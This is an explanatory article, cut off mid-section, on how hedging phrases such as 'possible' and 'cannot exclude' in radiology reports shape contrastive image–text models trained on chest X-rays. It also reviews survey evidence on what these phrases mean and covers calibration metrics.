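# How hedged and uncertain text shapes what contrastive image–text models learn

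## Radiology reports, hedging phrases and image–text training

A contrastive image–text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to match texts with images. The best-known design is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In radiology, such models train on X-rays and the reports that radiologists wrote about them, so nobody has to label by hand which X-rays show pneumonia. But the reports often mention pneumonia with hedging phrases such as "possible", "likely" or "cannot exclude", which express doubt about a finding (anything a radiologist reports as present, absent or doubtful in an image). Radiologists use these phrases inconsistently, and a model trained on their reports learns that inconsistency.

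Here is an invented report on one chest X-ray:

> Moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Possible pneumonia at the right base.

"Moderate left pleural effusion" is a definite positive mention of fluid around the left lung. "No pneumothorax" is a definite negative mention, meaning that no air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. "Possible pneumonia" is a hedged mention because the hedging phrase "possible" marks the finding as uncertain.

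A report labeler is a program that turns each report into a short list of labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced one that covers fourteen observations. The labeler searches the text for phrases that mention each observation, applies rules to classify the mentions, and merges them into one label per observation. For the invented report, it would produce "positive" for effusion, "negative" for pneumothorax, "uncertain" for pneumonia, and blanks for the other eleven.

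Contrastive models pair each image with its report as written. The text network processes the word "possible" along with all the others, and no rule specifies how to treat it. Report-writing models instead learn to produce the radiologist's words from the image, and they learn when to write "possible" from the images for which radiologists wrote it.

Much of the work on all these uses draws on one public collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. A study is one examination with a single report, often with a frontal and a side view. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019)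 presents a companion release that adds labels. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) lists MIMIC-CXR as the largest dataset for report-writing models and one of the main choices.

Radiologists dictated the MIMIC-CXR reports during routine care, with access to the reason for the examination, a summary of the patient's condition and earlier images. A "possible pneumonia" may therefore partly reflect a fever noted on the request form, which is not available to a model that receives only the image. Since July 2024, the collection has also included anonymous identifiers for the people involved in each study. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) lists an attending provider for every study and a resident radiologist for 83,021 of them, so a researcher could check whether different people use "possible" in the same way.

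### Why reports replaced hand labels

Before 2020, teams training chest X-ray classifiers could get labels in two ways, and *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) criticized both. Expert annotation was so expensive that most medical datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. Hand-written rules for extracting labels from reports made mistakes, covered few categories and worked poorly on reports written in another hospital's style. The paper's method, ConVIRT, was pretrained without labels by matching images to their reports. Its chest model used about 217,000 image–report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. On four classification tasks, ConVIRT needed only a tenth as many labeled examples to match or outperform a model pretrained on ImageNet.

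Within months, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which applied a simplified version of the same approach to 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Radiology researchers later used the method, which had started in their field, under CLIP's name.

The next radiology models still trained on reports but refined how they matched text to images. In *GLoRIA*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021) matched single words to regions of the image, because a disease often occupies a small part of an X-ray. They also objected that extracted labels are noisy and discard most of what a report contains. In *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) built a text network for radiology as part of a model called BioViL. They named negation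 and expressions of uncertainty among the things that distinguish reports from web captions. Radiologists routinely note the absence of pneumonia, for example, while photo captions rarely mention what is absent. But BioViL still used the standard matching loss, which gives a hedged report the same weight as a definite one.

The shortage that started all this persists: *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview from 2026, still calls good annotated data a bottleneck.

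### Contrastive training, step by step

The model trains on batches of image–report pairs. The image encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the text encoder turns each text into a list of the same length. ConVIRT feeds the text encoder a random sentence from the report each time, so the invented report would sometimes contribute only its hedged sentence. BioViL instead uses the report's Impression section, which summarizes the radiologist's assessment.

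The program then computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch. This number is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Three pairs give a table of nine similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal:

| | Text A: "Left pleural effusion" | Text B: "Clear lungs" | Text C: "Possible pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
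| Image B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Image C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Next comes the softmax, which converts a row of similarities into shares that add up to 1. The program divides each similarity by a number called the temperature, written τ, takes the exponential, and divides by the row's total. With τ = 0.1, the row for image C becomes 2, 4 and 5. The exponentials are 7.4, 54.6 and 148.4, and the shares are 0.035, 0.260 and 0.705. So the model puts 70.5% on the right text. The loss for that row is the negative logarithm of the right text's share:

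$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of image *i* and text *k*, and *N* is the number of pairs in the batch. The loss is 0.066 for image A, 0.143 for image B and 0.349 for image C, for an average of 0.186. The program then repeats the calculation down the columns, matching each text to the images, and gets an average of 0.204. CLIP takes the mean of the two directions, which is 0.195 here. A model that had learned nothing would give each text a one-third share, for a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

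Training changes both encoders to lower this loss. The push on each entry of the table (after division by the temperature) equals the target minus the current share. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* that the recipe is still widely used in radiology. They call the standard choice the paired-identity target, which is 1 for the image's own text and 0 for every other text in the batch. For image C, the pushes are +0.295 toward "Possible pneumonia", −0.260 away from "Clear lungs" and −0.035 away from "Left pleural effusion". If the batch held a second patient whose report also read "Possible pneumonia", the loss would push image C away from that text too.

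This calculation does not represent uncertainty separately, so the target for image C's text is 1 whether the text reads "pneumonia" or "possible pneumonia". A model can still learn to distinguish the two phrases, but only through their wording. If the images paired with "possible pneumonia" look different on average from those paired with "pneumonia", separating the phrases helps the model match images to text.

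The temperature matters whenever someone reads a model's output as a probability. A low temperature exaggerates small differences in similarity and a high one flattens them. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn its temperature during training, starting from 0.07 and with a floor of 0.01. Boecking and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5. For the same X-ray and report, the similarities of image C in the table give its own text a share of 42% at a temperature of 0.5, 71% at 0.1, 80% at 0.07 and more than 99.9% at 0.01.

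### Classification with two prompts

A trained model can classify images without further training, a method called zero-shot classification. A user writes two short text prompts, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The text encoder embeds both, the program compares each embedding with that of a new X-ray, and a softmax over the two similarities yields a number that looks like the probability of pneumonia.

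Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, used this procedure with CheXzero, a CLIP model they trained further on MIMIC-CXR. CLIP compares all the categories with one another, but one X-ray can show several findings at once, so they compared each finding with its own negation. On 500 test images, CheXzero reached a mean AUC of 0.889 over five findings, and ConVIRT, after additional training on all the available labels, reached 0.881. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CheXzero's yes-or-no answers were about as good as those of three radiologists.

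To get those yes-or-no answers, Tiu and colleagues picked the threshold for each finding that worked best on a set of labeled validation images, instead of cutting at 50%. This is sensible, and it means that the comparison with radiologists depends on the order of the scores and on well-chosen cutoffs, not on whether a score of 0.5 means even odds of disease.

The probability a contrastive model assigns to a finding may not reflect how uncertain the finding is, because it depends on the softmax temperature. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.32 with "pneumonia" and 0.28 with "no pneumonia". A softmax over the raw similarities gives pneumonia a probability of 51%. With a temperature of 0.07 the probability is 64%, and with 0.01 it is 98%.

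Tiu and colleagues warn that the model's performance may depend on the terminology of the training reports. If radiologists describe a condition without naming it, a prompt that names it may work poorly. Something similar could happen with a finding that radiologists mostly mention with a hedge. If pneumonia were such a finding, the word would rarely appear in the training reports without a hedge, and neither prompt would resemble most of the training text about it.

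### Ranking and calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model can rank cases very well and still be badly calibrated. For example, suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from ten X-rays, four from patients with pneumonia and six from healthy patients. It gives the four patients with pneumonia probabilities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.88, and the six healthy patients 0.92, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.66 and 0.64. The model ranks the patient with pneumonia higher in 23 of the 24 possible pairings with a healthy patient, but its average probability is 0.85, while only 40% of the patients have pneumonia.

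Of the 24 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model orders 23 correctly. Only the sick patient at 0.88 falls below a healthy one, at 0.92. The AUC is 23/24, or 0.96, which is excellent. Now group the same cases by stated probability:

| Stated probability | Cases | With pneumonia | Average stated | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
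| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.45. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. A doctor who read these outputs as probabilities would think that even the healthiest-looking patient here probably had pneumonia.

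The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for none. Lower is better, and this model gets 0.38. A forecaster who ignored the images and gave every patient 40%, the true share of pneumonia in the group, would get 0.24. That forecaster would also have an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, meaning perfect calibration but no ability to tell patients apart. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, makes the same point with a classifier that always answers 50%. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate cases, it is best read alongside ECE and AUC.

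ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions. Most findings are rare, so a model's outputs tend to cluster near zero, and groups of equal width put most cases in one group and few in the others. For this reason, *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses groups with equal numbers of cases. It also reports the Brier score relative to a constant forecast of the disease's overall frequency. A score of 0 means the model does no better than that forecast, and the model in the example scores −0.60.

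Real models can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models with a two-prompt softmax. For CheXzero and MedCLIP, all the probabilities of pneumothorax lay around 0.5, yet both models ranked cases acceptably, with mean AUCs over six findings of 0.78 and 0.83 on the MIMIC-CXR test set. A softmax over raw similarities, like the one that gave 51% above, would produce this pattern, though Sourget and colleagues do not identify the cause.

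All of these measures need reference labels, which in this field often come from another reading of the same kind of evidence. If the test labels come from a report labeler, a model can be well calibrated to what radiologists wrote but poorly calibrated to which patients had pneumonia. Irvin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having five radiologists create new labels for the CheXpert test images, though their consensus is still an opinion based on X-rays.

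### Meaning, learning and confidence

The phrase "possible pneumonia" raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is what the hedge means: how many of the patients whose reports contain it have pneumonia, and whether the radiologist who wrote it and the doctor who reads it would give similar estimates. Surveys and follow-up scans can answer this without a model. The second is what a model learns from the phrase, including where its embedding ends up relative to those of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and how this affects the image embeddings. The third is whether the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the X-rays to which it assigns a 30% probability of pneumonia show the disease.

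Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if every radiologist used "possible" for cases with exactly a 40% chance of pneumonia, the contrastive loss would not include the number 0.4, and the model's output would still change with the temperature. Conversely, a hospital with enough labeled cases of its own can correct a model's probabilities without knowing what "possible" meant in the training reports. So when a chest X-ray model is badly calibrated, hedged text is one of several possible causes, and it takes a separate experiment to show that it is responsible.

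## What "cannot exclude" means to those who write and read it

Most of the evidence on what hedging phrases mean comes from surveys of doctors. Some researchers gave doctors a phrase and asked how probable it made a diagnosis. Others gave them a level of certainty and asked which phrase they would write. The average answers rank the phrases in a sensible order, but individual doctors' answers vary widely, especially for "cannot exclude".

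### Surveys of writers and readers

In 2000, Hobby and colleagues collected the 18 most common expressions of probability from radiology reports and showed them to 11 clinicians: three radiologists, three rheumatologists and five orthopedic surgeons. Each clinician marked on a line how probable each expression made a diagnosis, and repeated the exercise on four occasions at least a week apart. The clinicians disagreed considerably over many common expressions. The same clinician also often gave different answers in different weeks, which suggests that even a single reader may have no fixed probability for a phrase. "Unlikely", "probable" and "definite" were among the more stable expressions. Eleven people are too few for precise estimates.

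Khorasani and colleagues (2003) had radiologists and referring doctors, who order the scans and read the reports, rank 15 phrases by certainty. The rankings agreed poorly. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology* lists three exceptions, "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", and counts how often radiologists at one academic hospital used them. Of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from summer 2016, 2,071 contained at least one of 16 certainty phrases, but only 119 contained one of the three agreed phrases. So when these radiologists used a certainty phrase, they mostly chose one that their readers interpret differently. Some senior radiologists never used the agreed phrases, while others used them in up to 14% of their reports that contained a certainty phrase.

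da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, adapted the ranking method at a cancer center in São Paulo. There, 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors placed ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favor):

| Term | Radiologists: mean (SD) | Range | Referring doctors: mean (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.21 (1.41) | 1–10 | 9.24 (0.99) | 6–10 |
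| Consistent | 9.00 (1.41) | 3–10 | 8.65 (1.52) | 4–10 |
| Suspicious | 8.20 (0.84) | 6–10 | 7.44 (1.11) | 5–9 |
| Suggestive | 7.80 (0.96) | 5–9 | 7.59 (1.13) | 5–10 |
| Probably | 7.75 (1.08) | 3–10 | 8.03 (0.80) | 6–9 |
| Possible | 6.93 (1.35) | 2–9 | 7.79 (1.25) | 5–9 |
| Indeterminate | 4.54 (1.87) | 1–10 | 4.91 (1.98) | 1–9 |
| Nonspecific | 4.48 (1.84) | 1–10 | 4.59 (2.36) | 1–10 |
| Less likely | 3.00 (1.04) | 1–7 | 3.35 (1.63) | 1–7 |
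| Unlikely | 2.66 (1.83) | 1–8 | 2.85 (1.52) | 1–9 |

Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.10 to 0.35. Yet the averages of the two groups are close, and differ most for "possible". The extreme ranges are somewhat suspect, because one respondent who read the scale upside down would be enough to give "compatible" a rank of 1. That mistake could also explain why the answers for "unlikely" varied so much here, when they were stable in the earlier surveys.

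In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, Shinagare, Lacson and colleagues (2019) asked 239 radiologists at an academic hospital which of 16 phrases they preferred for each of six levels of certainty, and 142 responded. The most common choices were "consistent with" for complete confidence (45%), "highly suggestive of" for very high likelihood (46%), "most likely" for high (31%), "may represent" for intermediate (51%), "unlikely" for low (47%) and "very unlikely" for very low (40%). Agreement among the radiologists, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

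Part of what that number measures is harmless. If one radiologist writes "likely" and another "probably" when both mean 75%, the difference misleads no reader, and a model could learn that the two words are synonyms. It is a problem when the same phrase means 20% in one report and 60% in another, but a survey of preferred phrases measures that only indirectly.

Surveys with fixed probability bands give more reassuring results. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, in *How certain are radiologists*, argue that a dozen phrases are hard to rank consistently. They asked 107 radiologists at a teaching hospital to sort 26 terms into five bands, from below 10% to above 90%, and described the 54 respondents as "fairly consistent". Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, used similar bands with 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors, and found a significant difference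 between the two groups on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with". In an earlier survey, Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, in *Radiology Reports*, found that most radiologists and most other doctors chose the same range on 26 of 36 questions.

These results are more compatible with the poor agreement found elsewhere than they may appear. Two departments can match on average while the people in them disagree with one another, as happened in São Paulo, and a band around 50% can include both a radiologist who means 40% and one who means 60%.

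### Probabilities for "cannot exclude"

"Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is literally true of almost any chest X-ray, so the words barely constrain the probability. In Lakhani and colleagues' study, radiologists gave "not excluded" an average score of 1.56, where 1 means below 10% and 2 means about 25%. The standard deviation of its scores, 0.74, was the largest of all 26 terms. If everyone had answered 1 or 2, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.5, so some of them thought the phrase meant even odds or better.

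*For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey in which 115 patients and 59 radiologists rated the likelihood conveyed by ten phrases, on a scale where 1 meant 0–25% and 2 meant 26–50%. For "metastatic disease cannot be excluded", both groups had a median of 2, but the patients' answers were significantly higher. The 95% intervals were 2.0 to 2.5 for patients and 1.6 to 1.9 for radiologists (presumably for the averages, since the radiologists' median lies outside theirs). *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?*, in Diagnostic Imaging, summarizes a survey in which many radiologists and primary care doctors chose the lowest available likelihood for "cannot exclude metastatic disease".

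They often chose the lowest likelihood for "may represent metastatic disease" too. This is odd because Lakhani and colleagues' radiologists put "may represent" at about 50%, and Shinagare and colleagues' radiologists preferred it for intermediate likelihood. Neither survey tied the phrase to a disease. The word "metastatic" may lower the estimate, or the difference may come from the hospitals and scales. In either case, a figure for "cannot exclude" from cancer reports may not apply to pneumonia.

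### Context and motives

The rest of the sentence also affects what a hedging phrase means. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) points out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different certainty, though both use "probably".

Radiologists also hedge for reasons other than to express a probability. The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) gives the example of a report saying that a small clot in the lung is "not entirely excluded". The referring doctor already knows that no scan excludes anything with certainty, so the sentence adds no medical information but shifts legal responsibility onto that doctor. An author quoted in Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain* says some radiologists write "likely" or "possible" when the diagnosis is certain because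 they are inexperienced, fear liability or believe imaging is never definitive. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) adds that radiologists also hedge to soften bad news and to leave room to reinterpret a condition that is still developing.

Readers react to these motives. Rosenkrantz (2017) showed doctors hypothetical reports on a small liver lesion found by chance. Farmer, Haas and colleagues (2024), in *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?*, cite the study's finding that 2% of doctors would order more imaging after "benign cyst" and 46% after "most likely a cyst". Zafar and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded". The added words should have changed little if doctors took "not excluded"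 to mean the low probability that radiologists assign to it. Many apparently read it as a warning that they would be to blame if they did nothing.

Defensive hedging is awkward for anyone training a model because the text doesn't show whether the radiologist suspects disease. A radiologist who adds "pneumonia cannot be excluded" to every hazy X-ray is writing partly out of fear of lawsuits, but a colleague who suspects pneumonia may write the same sentence. Variation in the use of "likely" is less of a problem because a radiologist who writes it for 60% and another who writes it for 80% are both describing the patient.

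### Lunguage++: turning phrases into probabilities

Because individual ratings are so unreliable, Rabaey and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. They started from Lunguage, a set of 1,473 MIMIC-CXR reports in which annotators had marked every finding and whether the radiologist was definite about it. Of its 14,049 findings, 2,066 are hedged. They used Gemini, a language model, to pick out the words that expressed doubt, and kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common was "or" (373 times), as in "pneumonia or atelectasis", followed by "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71).

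Four language models then compared the phrases two at a time. For each of the 861 possible pairs, each model was given ten pairs of real sentences with the name of the finding blanked out, and chose the sentence in which the finding was more certainly present, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. TrueSkill, a rating system from competitive gaming, treated each comparison as a match, raising the winning phrase's score and lowering the loser's, by more when the result was surprising. "Most likely" finished top with a score of 43.44 and "less likely" bottom with 7.07. The instructions partly guided where the models placed "cannot be excluded", because one of the three worked examples ranked a sentence with that phrase below one with "could be either".

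Six doctors (two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners) checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases. On average, they agreed with it on 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 66% for one of the general practitioners to 86% for the internist. Rabaey and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 among the doctors, which they call substantial agreement.

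The doctors' reported kappa of 0.72 may be too high. For the four language models, the paper reports a kappa of 0.860 and a raw agreement of about 86.5%, but with two possible answers, that level of agreement cannot produce a kappa above 0.73. The 0.860 looks like raw agreement mislabeled as kappa. If the doctors' 0.72 is also raw agreement, their kappa would be about 0.44.

Even 0.44 is higher than the agreement in São Paulo, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. A random pair of phrases is often easy to order, such as "most likely" and "cannot be excluded", whereas ranking a whole list requires choosing between "compatible" and "consistent". Agreeing on the order of phrases is also much easier than agreeing on their probabilities. Suppose one doctor reads "cannot exclude", "possible" and "likely" as 10%, 50% and 75%, and another reads them as 30%, 40% and 60%. They order every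 pair the same way, but their probabilities differ by up to 20 points.

So a ranking alone cannot supply probabilities, and Rabaey and colleagues had to bring them in from outside. They first gave each of the 2,066 mentions its own score μ by matching the full sentence against phrases already in the ranking, so that context counts. Then they converted the score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

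$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\mu-\mu_0)}}$$

Here α sets how steep the curve is, and μ₀ is the score that corresponds to a probability of 50%. Two known points determine both. Two radiologists each read ten sentences with "less likely" and ten with "most likely" and estimated the probability of the finding. Their estimates averaged 0.170 for "less likely" and 0.839 for "most likely". Pairing these averages with the scores 7.07 and 43.44, respectively, gives α = 0.089 and μ₀ = 24.89.

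Every probability in the dataset therefore depends on two radiologists. A mention with the average score, 22.62, gets a probability of 0.45. Two other radiologists might have answered 0.25 and 0.90, which would be ordinary answers given the surveys. Then α would be 0.091, μ₀ would be 19.19, and the same mention would get 0.58. The ranking would have stayed the same, but the average hedged finding would have changed from probably absent to probably present. Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that more experts would better capture this variability. The probabilities also measure what a sentence conveys, not how often such findings prove true.

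### Pneumonia and the enlarged heart

The counts in Lunguage++ do not depend on the sigmoid, and they show that radiologists hedge some findings far more than others:

| Finding | Definite positive | Hedged | Definite negative | Hedged share, leaving out definite negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 32 | 214 | 193 | 87% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 90 | 77 | 316 | 46% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 408 | 255 | 11 | 38% |
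| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 264 | 102 | 252 | 28% |
| Pleural effusion | 497 | 186 | 668 | 27% |
| Pneumothorax | 43 | 11 | 854 | 20% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 308 | 7 | 5 | 2% |

A radiologist can see the size of a heart on an X-ray. Pneumonia is an infection, and the X-ray shows only a hazy patch that fluid or collapsed lung could also cause. To tell which it is, a doctor needs to know about fever, blood tests and what happened next. So hedging about pneumonia more than heart size reflects a real difference in what the image can show, even if habit and fear add to it.

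Pneumonia is asserted outright in only 32 of its 439 mentions in these reports, or 7%. The rest are denials or hedges, so the bare prompt "pneumonia" resembles little of the text a model learns from, while "cardiomegaly" matches hundreds of mentions. Rabaey and colleagues estimate that the probability of pneumonia in the 214 hedged mentions ranges from 0.10 to 0.87, with an average of 0.42, so many of them lean toward absence. A program that labels all 214 "uncertain" discards that spread, which is why Rabaey and colleagues propose training image classifiers on the probabilities instead.

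The contrast between 214 to 32 and 7 to 308 is much too large to be due to chance in sampling. But all 1,473 reports come from one hospital, and the exact percentages could well differ elsewhere.

### Findings that go unmentioned

Rabaey and colleagues distinguish explicit uncertainty, which is doubt that a radiologist puts into words, from implicit uncertainty, which concerns findings that a report leaves out. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not mention that the heart is enlarged, and a reader then cannot tell whether the heart was normal or the radiologist was being brief.

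Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, cites a survey in which half of the referring doctors thought that the radiologist might not have looked at a feature if the report did not mention it. Slightly over half of the radiologists expected this.

To fill the gaps, radiologists, an oncologist and an AI researcher listed the signs that accompany each of 14 diagnoses in more than 80% of cases. Rabaey and colleagues' program adds those signs wherever a diagnosis appears in a report as present or possible. It added 4,761 findings, a third as many as the reports originally contained. It adds nothing for denied diagnoses, because "no pneumonia" does not imply that the lung looks clear.

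The added findings are guesses about what the radiologist saw, and nobody compared them with the images. Their probabilities are even rougher, because the program gives each sign the same probability as its diagnosis. If heart failure has a probability of 0.8 and enlarges the heart in 80% of cases, the probability of a heart enlarged by heart failure is 0.64. Other causes add an unknown amount, but the program assigns 0.8. Rabaey and colleagues list this among the limitations. In 107 places the added finding contradicted the original report, and the program kept the radiologist's version.

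For training on reports, omission may matter as much as hedging. A hedging phrase at least leaves a trace in the text.

### Whether radiologists should hedge less

Many radiologists regard hedging as a bad habit. Brady writes that "consistently hedged reports are useless" and make referring doctors lose respect for the profession. The stock phrase "clinical correlation recommended" asks the referring doctor to consider the patient's other symptoms. In a survey Brady cites, 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists thought it was meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility. Physicians quoted in AuntMinnie's *Radiology reports* complained that they had to interpret the radiologist's interpretation. Hedging does not even seem to protect radiologists legally, according to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology*, because vague reports more often lead to mismanagement and delayed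 care.

Others object that the doubt is real. Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh, in *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (2017), argue that radiologists face considerable uncertainty more often than not and that the challenge is to communicate it well. Waite, Brady and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026), argue that uncertainty cannot be eliminated from radiology because most findings do not point to a single disease. Brady had already conceded in 2018 that certainty is rare. Professional guidance is split along similar lines. Farmer and colleagues report that radiologists should document their level of doubt under the British guideline, but should avoid vague modifiers such as "possibly represents" under the one for Australia and New Zealand.

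*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* is one of the few papers to measure how much hedging is avoidable. Radiologists had left 15.5% of the original reports indeterminate. When reviewers reassessed the wording against set levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again, the figure fell to 12.0%. By that measure, imprecise language accounted for a little under a quarter of the indeterminate reports, and better wording would not have made the rest definite. The share may differ for chest X-rays, which show less than CT.

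Training can change how radiologists write. Zafar and colleagues counted 82 certainty phrases in 40 CT and MRI reports at a hospital in Karachi. After a teaching session, they counted 47 in 50 reports, and after a second session more than a year later, 57 in 50. Phrases of intermediate certainty fell from 52 to 26, then rose to 28. But the samples were small and covered different patients, and nobody checked whether the more confident reports were right. If a radiologist is 60% sure and learns to write "consistent with", the report becomes clearer but less accurate, and a model trained on it loses the only sign of doubt.

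A standard lexicon avoids that danger, at least in principle, because it lets radiologists express doubt in terms with fixed meanings. The best known is the five-level scale that Panicek and Hricak developed in 2009 (*How sure are you, doctor?*): "consistent with" for more than 90%, "suspicious for" or "probable" for about 75%, "possible" for about 50%, "less likely" for about 25% and "unlikely" for less than 10%. Each report includes the list, so the reader can look up what the radiologist meant. "Cannot exclude" is not on it. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* adapted the scale for cancer imaging, with the approval of more than 80% of an expert panel.

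In da Silva and colleagues' survey, 43 of the 50 referring doctors and 38 of the 56 radiologists were fully in favor of a standard lexicon. But adoption is slow. It took five years at the New York cancer center where Panicek and Hricak's lexicon originated, and *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes only modest to moderate increases in use where certainty scales were voluntary.

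A lexicon that assigns probabilities to hedging terms cannot be applied retroactively to the reports in MIMIC-CXR. Even when a radiologist follows one faithfully, "possible" means only that the radiologist puts the probability of disease at about 50%. The proportion of those patients who have the disease could still differ from half if the radiologist judges probabilities poorly, and a shared vocabulary does not improve that judgment.

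## Hedged X-ray reports checked against CT scans

A survey can establish what radiologists mean by "likely pneumonia", but finding out how many patients described this way have pneumonia requires a more accurate test of the same patients. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) paired 2,662 chest X-ray reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston with reports on CT scans taken within 12 hours of the X-rays. CT shows the chest in three dimensions and in far more detail, so they treated the X-ray report as a forecast and the CT report as the outcome.

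They found that radiologists were underconfident with low-certainty phrases such as "possibly", since the finding was present more often than the phrase implies, and overconfident with high-certainty phrases such as "likely". Calibration also varied a lot between findings and between radiologists. That variation is easier to trust than the general pattern, because the method would produce much the same pattern even if the radiologists were perfectly calibrated.

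### Phrases as distributions

Wang and colleagues give each phrase a distribution instead of the single probability that Rabaey and colleagues gave each hedged mention. The distribution is a curve over the values from 0% to 100% that is high where the phrase's meaning probably lies. A radiologist may use "likely" to mean a range of probabilities, and that range may differ between radiologists. *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, from MIT News, describes two of the curves. The curve for "consistent with" has a sharp peak between 90% and 100%, while the curve for "may represent" has a broad hump centered on 50%.

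The curves are beta distributions with parameters α and β. The mean is α/(α+β), and the curve gets narrower as α and β grow. Wang and colleagues chose the parameters so that each curve had the same mean and variance as the answers in a survey. For an unhedged statement that a finding is present or absent, all the weight is on 1 or 0, respectively.

In the survey, 142 radiologists picked a phrase for each of six levels of certainty. The share who picked "possibly" was 4.9% for the 0–5% level, 17.6% for 10–25%, 16.9% for 25–75% and 0.7% for 75–90%. A rough fit, with each answer placed at the middle of its band and the shares rescaled to add up to 1, has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.19. This gives a beta distribution with α = 1.4 and β = 3.2.

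The original shares for "possibly" add up to only 40% because the survey asked radiologists to choose a phrase for each level of certainty, and at every level most chose some other phrase. Using these shares to work out what "possibly" means assumes that every level of certainty comes up equally often in practice. If the 25–75% level came up twice as often as the others, the mean would be 0.36 instead of 0.30. The center of each curve therefore depends partly on how often radiologists face each level of certainty, which the survey did not measure.

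### Scoring one phrase

The usual ECE sorts cases into groups by stated probability. A phrase with a distribution has no single stated probability, so Wang and colleagues split each report across all the groups, in proportion to how much of the phrase's curve falls in each. The observed frequency in group *m* is then a weighted average:

$$\hat r_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

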